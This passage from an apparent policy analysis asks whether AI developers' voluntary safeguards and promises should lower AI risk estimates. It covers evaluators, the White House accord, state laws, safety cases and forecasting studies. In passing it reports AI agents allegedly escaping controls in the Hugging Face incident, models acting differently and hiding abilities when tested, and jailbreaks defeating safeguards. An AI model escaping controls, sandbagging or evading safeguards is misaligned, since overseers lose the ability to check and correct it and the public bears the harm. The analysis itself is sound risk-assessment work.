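Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent,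 which includes holding no shares in the company they assess.

METR's finding about Anthropic's pace is some evidence against the worry that it will go easy on the company, since the result was awkward for a chief executive who had just called for a slowdown. But readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the company had made the cuts. (METR's work on this assessment began before the embedded programme and was separate from it.)

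The reports make it easier for an assessor to judge whether Anthropic has kept its promises, but the assessor must partly trust METR instead of the company. NRC inspectors, by contrast, answer to the government, and a nuclear plant can't end their access by not renewing an agreement.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out the four things each company agreed to have:

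- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and prevent them from breaking into computer systems.
- A team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure problems are fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the process.

The accord has no common auditor, no standard way of testing and no penalty for breaking it. Each company chooses its own auditor and tests, so two companies could comply while checking very different things. Trump announced a federal task force on AI a few days later, but in early October El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord.

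The accord now has some deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, describes a meeting between the task force and the companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day.

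Deadlines make a promise easier to check, which addresses one of Wang and colleagues' complaints about the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring mechanism. But meeting a deadline doesn't show that an audit was thorough, and a company could meet the first one by hiring an auditor who sees very little. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has already described its four assessors as supporting its commitments under the accord, so the dispute over their access is also about what the accord requires.

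The accord also covers fewer companies than the 2023 commitments did. Microsoft and Amazon, which both scored above average in the earlier study, have not signed it, and neither has any Chinese developer.

### From promise to legal duty

The signatories accepted that governments might later turn the accord's measures into law. Some older promises have already gone through that change:

| Law | What it requires of the largest developers | From when | Who enforces it |
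|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents | 1 January 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general |

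In Europe, companies can show that they meet their legal duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Zhang and colleagues explain that a company that doesn't sign the code has to show this in some other way. The code asks for a safety framework before a model goes on the market and sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

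California's law comes closest to turning the Seoul promise into a legal requirement. A large developer must now publish a safety framework and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights, the area where companies disclosed the least in 2024. Developers must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

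New York's law is similar, but as of December 2026 it is a few weeks from taking effect, so an assessor estimating this year's risk can't count it as an enforced duty. A presidential order of December 2025 was directed against the state laws, but Zhang and colleagues think that generally only Congress could override them.

Safety promises can also have legal consequences under laws that aren't specific to AI. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls, and he calls its safety promises deceptive. OpenAI says it has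 worked openly to fix a problem that every major AI company has found, and that the lawsuit singles it out.

If Bonta wins, a company that advertises its safeguards will have a stronger reason to maintain them, but it might also decide to promise less. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the lawsuit seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. Bonta counts 80 known incidents. At one violation each, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently. The larger threat is that Bonta also wants the judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits.

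None of these laws requires the employee-like access that Amodei and Altman promised. The two state laws also don't set a level of danger at which a company has to stop. California requires a developer to follow its own framework, but lets it change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after that law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent this.

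## How do current AI risk estimates treat developers' safeguards?

Published risk estimates differ widely in how they count developers' safeguards and promises. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, for example, mattered only to estimates that had counted on that promise. Some analysts assume that attackers can use all of a model's capabilities, which gives the developer's safeguards no credit. Others estimate the risk while the safeguards are working. Hardly anyone estimates how the risk would change if the developer later weakened them.

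A safeguard is a measure operating on or around a model, not a promise of one. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that block harmful answers, and check who their users are.

### Developers' own assessments

OpenAI published its first scheme for grading how dangerous its models are, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Staff gave each model two scores for each type of danger, one before safeguards and one after, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its scores after safeguards were medium or lower. The two scores correspond to inherent and residual risk. Readers could compare them to see when a release depended on safeguards, as it would for a model that scored high before safeguards and medium after.

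In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the paired scores with two levels of capability, High and Critical. Staff now judge what a model can do, then whether its safeguards are good enough for that level. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition of High for cyberattacks, which covers models that can automate attacks from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets" and doesn't mention safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold, by contrast, is met if a model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends partly on who can access the model, so anyone applying this threshold may have to decide how much credit to give safeguards before knowing whether the model has reached it.

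Developers report these judgements in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and protections. In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI rated the model High for cyberattacks. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI responded by adding safeguards and starting a programme for trusted users. It also treated the model as High for biological threats, and used its tests to argue that the model was below Critical.

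The card's "Below Critical" claim is about the model's ability, so it would still hold if somebody stole the model and removed its protections. The conclusion that the model is "safe enough to release" would not, because it depends on those protections.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, also from April 2026, is harder to interpret. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

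- CB-1 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed it in May 2025, and did the same for Opus 4.7.
- CB-2 is for models that could significantly help better-resourced teams to cause far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed it.

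The card acknowledges that, at face value, "many models already" give significant help to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic considers this reading too literal and expects to revise the wording. Its policy calls for a compelling argument that the model doesn't make it significantly more likely that individuals or small teams will cause a catastrophe. An assessor needs to know whether such an argument succeeds because the model lacks the ability or because safeguards block its use.

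Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so nothing in it was triggered when the Mythos Preview model was better at attacking networks than GPT-5.5. Anthropic still limited the model to selected organisations, as the previous section described. An assessor who read only the policy would have given no credit for this limit. But since no written threshold required the restriction, it's also hard to say under what conditions Anthropic would lift it.

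### Tests with safeguards on and off

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. These results measure what the models can do in a controlled setting. They don't show how many members of the public could get either model to attack a real company, which also depends on whether the model refuses, how its use is monitored and who has access to it.

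If a model with safeguards fails a harmful task, it may have refused or been unable to do it. Testers can separate the two by also testing a version without safeguards. Comparing both versions then gives a rough measure of the safeguards' effectiveness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes 60 of 100 harmful tasks without safeguards and 3 with them. The safeguards stopped 57 of the 60 tasks the model could do, or 95%, so their effectiveness in the first section's formula would be 0.95.

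That 0.95 applies only to these testers and the time they had. Real attackers may have months, and once one finds a way through, others can copy it. If somebody posts a universal jailbreak online (an attack that gets a model to answer any question as if it had no safeguards), effectiveness could drop close to zero in a day, even if the developer changes nothing.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. Anterola and colleagues note that 2 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. By the same method, ten failed attempts to get past a safeguard would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. Testing a model without safeguards doesn't give an upper limit on its ability either. On the simulated network, models did up to 59% better when testers raised the amount of text they could process and produce from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short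 pieces of text), with no sign of the improvement levelling off.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second International AI Safety Report for over 30 governments and international bodies, warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. A model could hide an ability in a capability test, or refuse more reliably than usual in a safeguard test.

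### Turning test results into a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer worried about misuse by novices with less than $30,000 to spend. The developer pays a team to get past the safeguards and records how long each harmful request takes them. Banned testers keep their accounts, but the developer adds the time they would have needed to open new ones, as measured by a separate team.

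The developer then combines these times with estimates of how long people would persist. Suppose, using invented numbers, 100 people a year consider causing some large-scale harm, and anyone who works at it long enough succeeds. Success takes 12 months without AI and 4 months with a model that has no safeguards. Getting around safeguards adds 5 months.

| Situation | Time needed | People willing to spend that long |
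|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 12 months | 2 |
| Model without safeguards | 4 months | 20 |
| Model with safeguards | 9 months | 5 |

The model adds 18 successful attempts a year without safeguards and 3 with them, so the safeguards are credited with preventing 15. If a jailbreak cuts the 5-month delay they cause to a few days, most of those 15 attempts succeed.

In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer continues testing after release and has to act before the estimated risk passes its limit. They assume the developer needs a month to respond, and they require it to estimate how much risk could build up during that month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

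A month is a reasonable allowance for repairing a safeguard, but it doesn't cover a developer that decides to stop using it. A separate claim in the argument covers that case: safeguards "will be kept in place and maintain effectiveness" for as long as the model is available. Tests of the safeguards can't support the claim that they will be kept in place, because that depends on what the developer chooses to do.

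Some of the example's safeguards would be easier to abandon than others. Refusal training is mostly finished before release, but the developer has to keep updating its models every 24 hours to fix new weaknesses and keep paying the outsiders who report them. Refusal training would therefore do better on the NRC's question about continuing cost.

### The 2025 forecast of biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The respondents estimated how likely people were, in 2028, to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. They did this first without conditions and then assuming that AI had reached certain abilities.

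| What the experts had to assume | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make the virus, but mitigations are in place | 0.4% |

The mitigations in the last row include more than developers' voluntary efforts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* lists protection against jailbreaks, a requirement that developers keep their most capable models' weights private, and laws in major economies requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. An assessor therefore can't use the 0.4% estimate to determine how much credit to give a company that protects its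 own model while DNA sellers remain unregulated.

Only the 0.3% is an unconditional forecast. To produce it, each expert had to judge how quickly AI would advance and which safeguards would exist by 2028. Each of the other figures is a conditional forecast, in which an assumption replaces part of that judgement.

### How a conditional figure turns into a prediction

Readers can easily lose track of those assumptions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the mitigations cut the risk in the influenza scenario from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 68%. The abstract omits the 1.25% and compares the 0.4% with 1.5%, so someone who read only the abstract could think the reduction was 73%. This mistake makes little practical difference.

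A worse mistake would be to drop the condition. Imagine a minister who reads the abstract and announces that experts expect AI to raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to only 0.4%. The experts said this would happen if a set of measures were in place, and they weren't predicting that governments and companies would adopt them. Suppose AI does enable half of non-experts to make the virus, and there is an even chance that all the measures are in place, with none of them in place otherwise. The risk is then the average of 0.4% and 1.25%, or about 0.8%, which is twice the minister's figure. (The average is only approximate, because both numbers are medians across the panel.)

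A campaigner could make the opposite mistake by quoting 1.5% as the experts' forecast. That mistake became more tempting when one of the conditions attached to the figure was met. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found by April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most participants had expected this after 2030.

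An expert who learned about o3 should probably have raised their estimate some way from 0.3% towards 1.5%. However, the 1.5% still includes that expert's guess about safeguards, and the safeguards changed too. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

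An AI model's good performance on a written test may also add less risk than forecasters assumed. The group Active Site ran a randomised trial in mid-2025 to measure how much access to AI models improved people's laboratory skills. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results. They also thought that a fivefold improvement from AI in a later trial would go with only a doubling of the risk of an outbreak.

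### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others said. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 types of risk would cause a catastrophe in the next five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

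The study did cover risk with and without added mitigation. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continued their existing practices but added nothing specific to AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they also made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Type of risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
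|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The "business as usual" scenario includes the full effect of whatever developers were already doing to reduce risk in late 2025, so it does not show the risk without safeguards. Both scenarios assume that those practices continue. About three months after the final round, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which was part of what the experts had to hold constant.

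The study counts some of the danger of backsliding under competition, the risk that developers release unsafe systems because they are racing each other. The experts gave this risk a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. That figure can't simply be added to the others, because a cyberattack caused by a rushed model release could count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur.

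The difference between the two columns also can't be used to credit a particular safeguard with reducing risk. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short and accept that experts may have imagined different sets of policies. The experts weren't asked how likely either scenario was, so neither column is a prediction of what will happen.

The estimated probabilities may be too high. Specialists in a danger tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The comparison between scenarios is somewhat less affected, because the same people answered both questions.

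### Timelines that leave out slowing down

The AI Futures Project, a research group, forecasts when AI systems will reach certain abilities. These forecasts are conditional on progress being as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out voluntary slowing, such as a developer's decision to pause, and government-imposed delays.

Assuming that nobody slows down is a sensible way to study what the technology allows, because the forecaster doesn't also have to predict company politics. But a reader who wants to know when something will happen has to account for a possible slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of some milestone by 2030 if nobody slows down, and a 20% chance if the leading developers slow down for two years. If the chance of such a slowdown is 25%, the overall chance is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 20%, or 42.5%.

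Short pauses, such as OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026, make little difference to a calculation like this because they are small compared with the uncertainty in any such forecast. But a coordinated slowdown lasting years could make the conditional date a poor prediction, even if the forecaster had judged the technology perfectly.

### Models of cyber risk

Quantitative risk models have to put a number on safeguards, even if that number is zero. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each type, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. It then estimates how AI would change each factor.

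The estimates did not credit safeguards with reducing risk. They assumed that attackers have complete access to a model's dangerous abilities, either by getting round the safeguards of a private model or by altering one whose weights are public. They also compared a world with little or no use of AI to one where every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it.

On these assumptions, the AI systems available at the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The result is useful to a company deciding which defences to strengthen, since it can't rely on every developer's safeguards. It would probably overstate next year's losses if used as a forecast, because some attackers will be refused, banned or slow to try AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

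Anterola and colleagues give safeguards explicit values. They first estimate the extra harm that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause if anyone could use it online. For ransomware and similar attacks on large firms, for example, they assume that AI adds 5,000 attempts a year, that 60% succeed, and that each success costs $4 million, which comes to $12 billion. All the types of attack together add $67.9 billion a year. They then multiply the harm from each type of attacker by a number for how the developer releases the model:

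| Who can use the model | Exposure compared with open online access | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with public weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, online, with safety filters | 45–60% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.1–9% | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0% | Under $0.01 billion |

The range for vetted users reflects how well different attackers could pass the checks. The researchers assume that amateurs would rarely get through, while government hackers could pose as legitimate customers. They compare the totals with a reference level of $1 billion a year. The model would stay below that level only if safeguards cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be under open access.

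The researchers acknowledge that their exposure numbers are guesses. Replacing them with evidence would require measuring how often impostors pass identity checks, how often jailbreaks work, and how well developers protect their models from theft. The starting figure for harm is also weak, because the risk model attributes $49.9 billion a year even to AI that never completed the full attack on the simulated network. If that were right, ordinary public AI models would have been at about 50 times the $1 billion reference level before Mythos Preview existed, so that level is a poor test of what is new about Mythos Preview. The risk model also leaves out defenders' use of AI.

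Even with guessed values, the risk model can be used to estimate how long a safeguard has to last, though the researchers didn't do this calculation. Suppose a developer normally limits an AI model to vetted users, but its checks fail for part of the year, letting anyone use the model. If harm builds up evenly, the yearly total passes $1 billion after a little under four days of open access. Because the researchers' figure for worldwide cybercrime is so uncertain, the threshold could be anywhere from about one to 25 days. As with the full-face respirators in the workshop, a short lapse matters more when the measure is more protective. A theft of the model's weights would be worse, since the developer couldn't take them back.

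| Estimate | Safeguards assumed | Was their persistence tested? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 risk scores | None in one score, working safeguards in the other | Not part of the scores |
| OpenAI's High and Critical levels | None for the level, adequate safeguards for release | Not part of the levels |
| Attack on a simulated network | Measures ability, not protection | No |
| Safety case by Clymer and colleagues | Several, with testing after release | Partly: sudden failure for a month, but continued use is a separate claim |
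| Biological risk of 0.3% in Williams and colleagues | Whatever each expert expected | No |
| Biological risk of 0.4% in Williams and colleagues | Jailbreak protection, private weights and legally required screening | No, assumed to be in place |
| Business as usual in Saeri and colleagues | Existing practices continue | No |
| Pragmatic mitigations in Saeri and colleagues | Existing practices and unspecified additions | No |
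| AI Futures Project timelines | No voluntary slowing | No, the condition excludes it |
| Cyber models by Murray and colleagues | None that stops an attacker | Not needed, since safeguards get no credit |
| Cyber model by Anterola and colleagues | A guessed value for each type of release | No |

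## Should AI developers' commitments lower the estimated risk?

A safeguard that already works should lower an estimate of today's risk. A promise about the future deserves less credit, and sometimes none, depending on how likely the developer is to keep it and what people will use the estimate for. Assessors could reach other answers, because they could use any of at least three rules to decide what counts.

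An example from the previous section shows how much the rules' estimates differ. An AI model adds 18 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 3 with them. Suppose no law requires the safeguards, but the developer has promised to keep them. An assessor estimates an 80% chance that the developer will keep them throughout next year and a 20% chance that it will drop them on 1 January.

| Rule | What earns credit | Attacks this year | Attacks next year |
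|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement only | Measures that a government can compel | 18 | 18 |
| Observed operation | Safeguards that somebody has seen working | 3 | 3, if the assessor assumes they continue |
| Credibility weighting | Working safeguards, plus promises in proportion to the chance that the developer keeps them | 3 | 6 |

(The last figure is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 18.)

### Who supports each rule?

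EPA counts only enforceable limits when it calculates a factory's potential to emit, and the NRC came close to this rule in 1995 with a policy of giving voluntary measures no credit in its main calculation. Neither agency was writing about AI, and applying the rule to AI risk estimates is a hypothetical position, but critics of the industry supply much of the case for it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several ways of governing AI and finds that developers' voluntary commitments cover the most capable systems but have the weakest institutional design. Developers write the commitments, define what safety means and judge whether they have met their own standards.

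This rule separates voluntary practices from enforceable ones too sharply. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force, because American courts can find a company negligent for falling short of reasonable practice. It describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one. The court based its decision on the cost of a radio compared with the value of the cargo lost without one. A court might similarly hold an AI developer to a safety standard that the developer never signed.

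But a negligence claim usually comes after the harm. Kierans and colleagues also compare AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than the industry could pay. The threat of a lawsuit might raise the assessor's 80% somewhat, but it is much weaker than a permit that lets a regulator act before anyone is hurt.

Engineers model the risk of an existing nuclear plant based on how it has been observed to operate. In AI, the safety case by Clymer and colleagues takes the same approach to safeguards that testers have tried to break. The "business as usual" scenario in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is similar, although nobody checked that the existing practices worked. Under that scenario, the experts gave 18 of the 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%. Much of the safety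 they hoped for would therefore come from measures that a rule based on observed operation wouldn't count yet.

Credibility weighting resembles what Travers called "measured credit" for voluntary nuclear programmes. The joint policy on endangered species, published in the Federal Register (2003), is stricter, because officials can't give a doubtful promise partial credit, such as 60%. Neither policy was written for AI developers, so applying credibility weighting to their promises is a hypothetical alternative.

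### Accuracy

An assessor who ignores working safeguards overstates the current risk. In the example, reporting 18 attacks this year would overstate the number sixfold. Ignoring safeguards would also give two developers with equally capable models the same estimate, even if one spends heavily on safeguards and the other has none. A government with only a few inspectors couldn't tell from those estimates where to send them.

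The best reply is that outsiders often can't tell whether a safeguard works. Kierans and colleagues argue that developers' testing and risk management are too opaque for outsiders to verify their safety claims, so an "observed" safeguard may be one that the developer has only reported.

Lack of enforcement is a good reason to give a developer's voluntary safeguards less credit in a risk estimate, but seldom a reason to give them none. Suppose we would expect 18 attacks without the safeguards, and the developer claims they prevent 15. If they prevent only half that many, the correct estimate is 10.5, which is still well below 18. The safeguards should get no credit if there is no evidence that they work, or if the question is what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model.

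Even if assessors are right to lower the current risk estimate because of a voluntary safeguard, that doesn't justify lowering next year's estimate by the same amount. A successful test in March is weak evidence about whether the developer will still be paying for the safeguard in December.

### Precaution

Developers can change their commitments without anyone's agreement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that rivals can undercut a company that spends money on safety, which puts pressure on companies to weaken their commitments. The people who bear the risk are mostly not the ones making the decision. The experts in the Delphi study thought that AI users and the public were most vulnerable, while developers and governments had most of the responsibility for preventing harm.

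Competition could make several developers abandon their safeguards together. In the earlier example of five operators, the yearly chance of disaster is 1.0% if all of them follow the practice and 9.6% if none do. A one-in-five chance that they all stop raises the overall chance to 2.7%, most of which comes from the case where they all stop.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competition between developers who each gain from getting ahead but share the danger. The modelled risk is 75.0% if they race and 4.1% if they coordinate. If every developer had to devote a 25% share to safety, the risk from racing would fall only to 53.6%, because each would still gain as much from speeding up. Likewise, the audits in September's White House accord could reduce risk in this model without slowing the race. These percentages depend on how the model represents the race,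 so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

However, the risk of backsliding is a weaker reason to count only enforced practices than it first appears, because governments also reverse their policies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that Executive Order 14179 revoked earlier orders that had established federal AI safety requirements. Anyone who had given those requirements full credit because they were official would have had to revise their estimate, just like anyone who had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause.

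Caution can also lead to bad policy. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. An assessor who always assumes that promises will fail pushes governments to act early, whether or not the evidence supports doing so. Precaution is a good reason to show decision-makers the risk without the promise, as long as that figure isn't presented as a forecast.

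### Incentives

Developers have less reason to reduce risk voluntarily if doing so can't change their assessments. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service accepts a version of this argument. Under its *Policy Regarding Voluntary Prelisting Conservation Actions*, if a landowner helps a species before the government lists it as threatened or endangered, the landowner or someone else can use the benefit to offset harm they cause after the listing.

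The joint species policy also encourages people to act early by telling them in advance what officials will look for. According to the Federal Register notice, last-minute agreements often have little chance of affecting a listing decision, because there may be no time to review them and their sponsors are less able to show that they will work. Travers also wanted to encourage voluntary programmes, but insisted on "meaningful assurance" about their scope, effort and duration before they could replace regulation.

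The offset rewards a landowner without anyone overstating how safe the species is. The joint policy can change the listing decision itself, so officials must be certain that the plan improves the species' prospects. As with the offset, a government could reward careful AI developers with contracts or faster approvals without changing its risk estimate. Lowering the estimate to encourage good behaviour would make it too low on average.

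### Volunteering to avoid a rule

Companies may want credit mainly because it helps them avoid regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this in three steps. Companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public sees the cuts and decides whether to pay the cost of organising and lobbying for a stricter rule. Companies then produce and sell goods under whatever rule results.

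Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule would be worth $10 million to the public, but campaigning for it would cost $4 million. The public would be $6 million better off. If companies volunteer measures worth slightly more than $6 million, the public has no reason to campaign, and the companies avoid the stricter rule. (The full model is kinder to the public, because voluntary cuts can also improve what people would get if they campaigned anyway, so companies have to offer more.)

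Maxwell and colleagues show that both sides can gain from such an arrangement if lobbying works in certain ways. But they assume companies can't reverse the voluntary cuts, for example because the cleaner process is part of the factory. An AI developer can rewrite its policy. It could offer $6 million worth of safety, wait for the campaign to end, then withdraw the offer, and the public would need another $4 million to campaign again. The result therefore doesn't apply to promises that a developer can revoke.

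Maxwell and colleagues' evidence from the United States also suggests that companies do more voluntarily when they fear regulation. Releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and states where more people belonged to conservation groups released less for the same value of industrial shipments. The researchers used membership as an indirect measure of the threat of new rules. They allowed for income, population and the possibility that pollution itself affected membership, but other differences between the states might still explain part of the result. If the threat did cause the cuts, companies could reverse them once it was removed.

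Some companies may hide how much they can do to reduce harm. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016) models a firm that might prevent a law by regulating itself. If the law passes anyway, regulators can demand more from that firm than from firms that pollute more, because it has shown that it can comply. An AI developer with unusually good safeguards might keep quiet for the same reason, and giving it some credit for them in risk assessments could make it more willing to disclose them.

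Voluntary programmes don't always prevent binding rules, which is the best reply to the worry that they help firms avoid regulation. Inaraja Vera points to a programme that EPA started in 2007 to reduce the use of certain refrigerants, which became subject to a ban in 2010. EPA also regulated PFAS, a group of synthetic chemicals, years after starting a voluntary programme for some of them. Such programmes can make later rules easier to pass by getting firms used to the new technology. AI safety frameworks may be another case, since California now requires large developers to publish them, as some developers had already promised to do in Seoul.

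These cases don't show whether the rules would have come sooner without the voluntary programmes. Some programmes offer participants protection from regulation. Inaraja Vera describes a Minnesota programme to reduce water pollution that promised farmers an exemption from future regulation if they joined.

### Circularity

A government might use a developer's promise as a reason not to make it binding. The estimate of 6 attacks next year includes an 80% chance that the developer keeps its safeguards, and a rule requiring them would lower the estimate to 3. The government might decide that preventing 3 attacks isn't worth the cost of the rule and announce that it won't impose one.

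But suppose the developer was keeping the safeguards partly to avoid the rule, and the chance that it will keep them now falls to 40%. The expected number of attacks rises to 12 (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 18). The rule would have prevented 9 attacks, three times as many as the government thought.

The NRC's 1995 guidelines made this mistake possible because they treated a voluntary programme that worked as needing no rule. That policy makes sense if people would follow the practice anyway, since a rule would then add costs but little safety. Counting a promise therefore isn't circular in itself. The mistake, as with the workshop's masks, is to assume that the 80% still holds once the threat of a rule is gone. The assessor needs the 40%, which is harder to estimate because nobody has seen how the developer behaves without that threat.

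Officials can also limit the damage by being ready to reconsider their decisions, as they are under the joint species policy. That works less well for AI if the first sign of trouble could be a catastrophe. The government would have to reconsider as soon as a developer weakened its safeguards, so it would need to know which safeguards were in use.

### Three kinds of AI commitment

The NRC's four characteristics can help an assessor judge how likely an AI developer is to continue a risk-reducing practice that no rule requires. The application to AI below is the author's, not the NRC's, and other people could reasonably give developers' commitments more or less credit.

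| Commitment | Credit for a prediction | Credit for a decision on regulation |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard running on a deployed model | Most of its measured effect for the next few months, and less for later years | Partial, according to the chance that it would continue without a rule |
| A promise to pause at a danger threshold | Little | None in the main calculation, and full credit only as a sensitivity test |
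| Support for a coordinated slowdown | None directly, though it may slightly raise the chance of a slowdown | None |

An AI developer might use a filter that blocks answers about making dangerous viruses. It still has to pay for computing power and for staff who repair the filter's weaknesses, but it has already paid to build the filter, which now works. It has probably also described the filter in writing, and several companies use similar protection. These are good reasons to expect the filter to be there next month, but weaker reasons to expect it in three years, when a rival might be offering a faster model without one.

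A promise to pause, by contrast, is easy to keep until a model reaches the threshold. After that, the company may lose its lead and much of its income for as long as the pause lasts. The assessor should therefore consider what the company would lose at the point when it has to pause. A written promise helps only a little, since Anthropic's was in writing too. Pausing at a set threshold isn't standard practice, and many companies haven't defined the threshold clearly. The pauses of 2026 did not test a promise of this kind.

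A company's promise to pause if its model crosses the threshold may reduce the total risk only slightly, even if the company might keep it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the company recognises when its model has crossed the threshold, and a 30% chance that it then pauses. If one of the five operators shuts down, the yearly chance of disaster falls by about 19%. The promise therefore lowers the estimated yearly risk by 0.7 × 0.3 × 19%, or about 4%. A forecaster can include that reduction, but someone deciding whether to require pauses shouldn't rely on it, because the company will be under the most pressure to break its promise when a rule would matter most.

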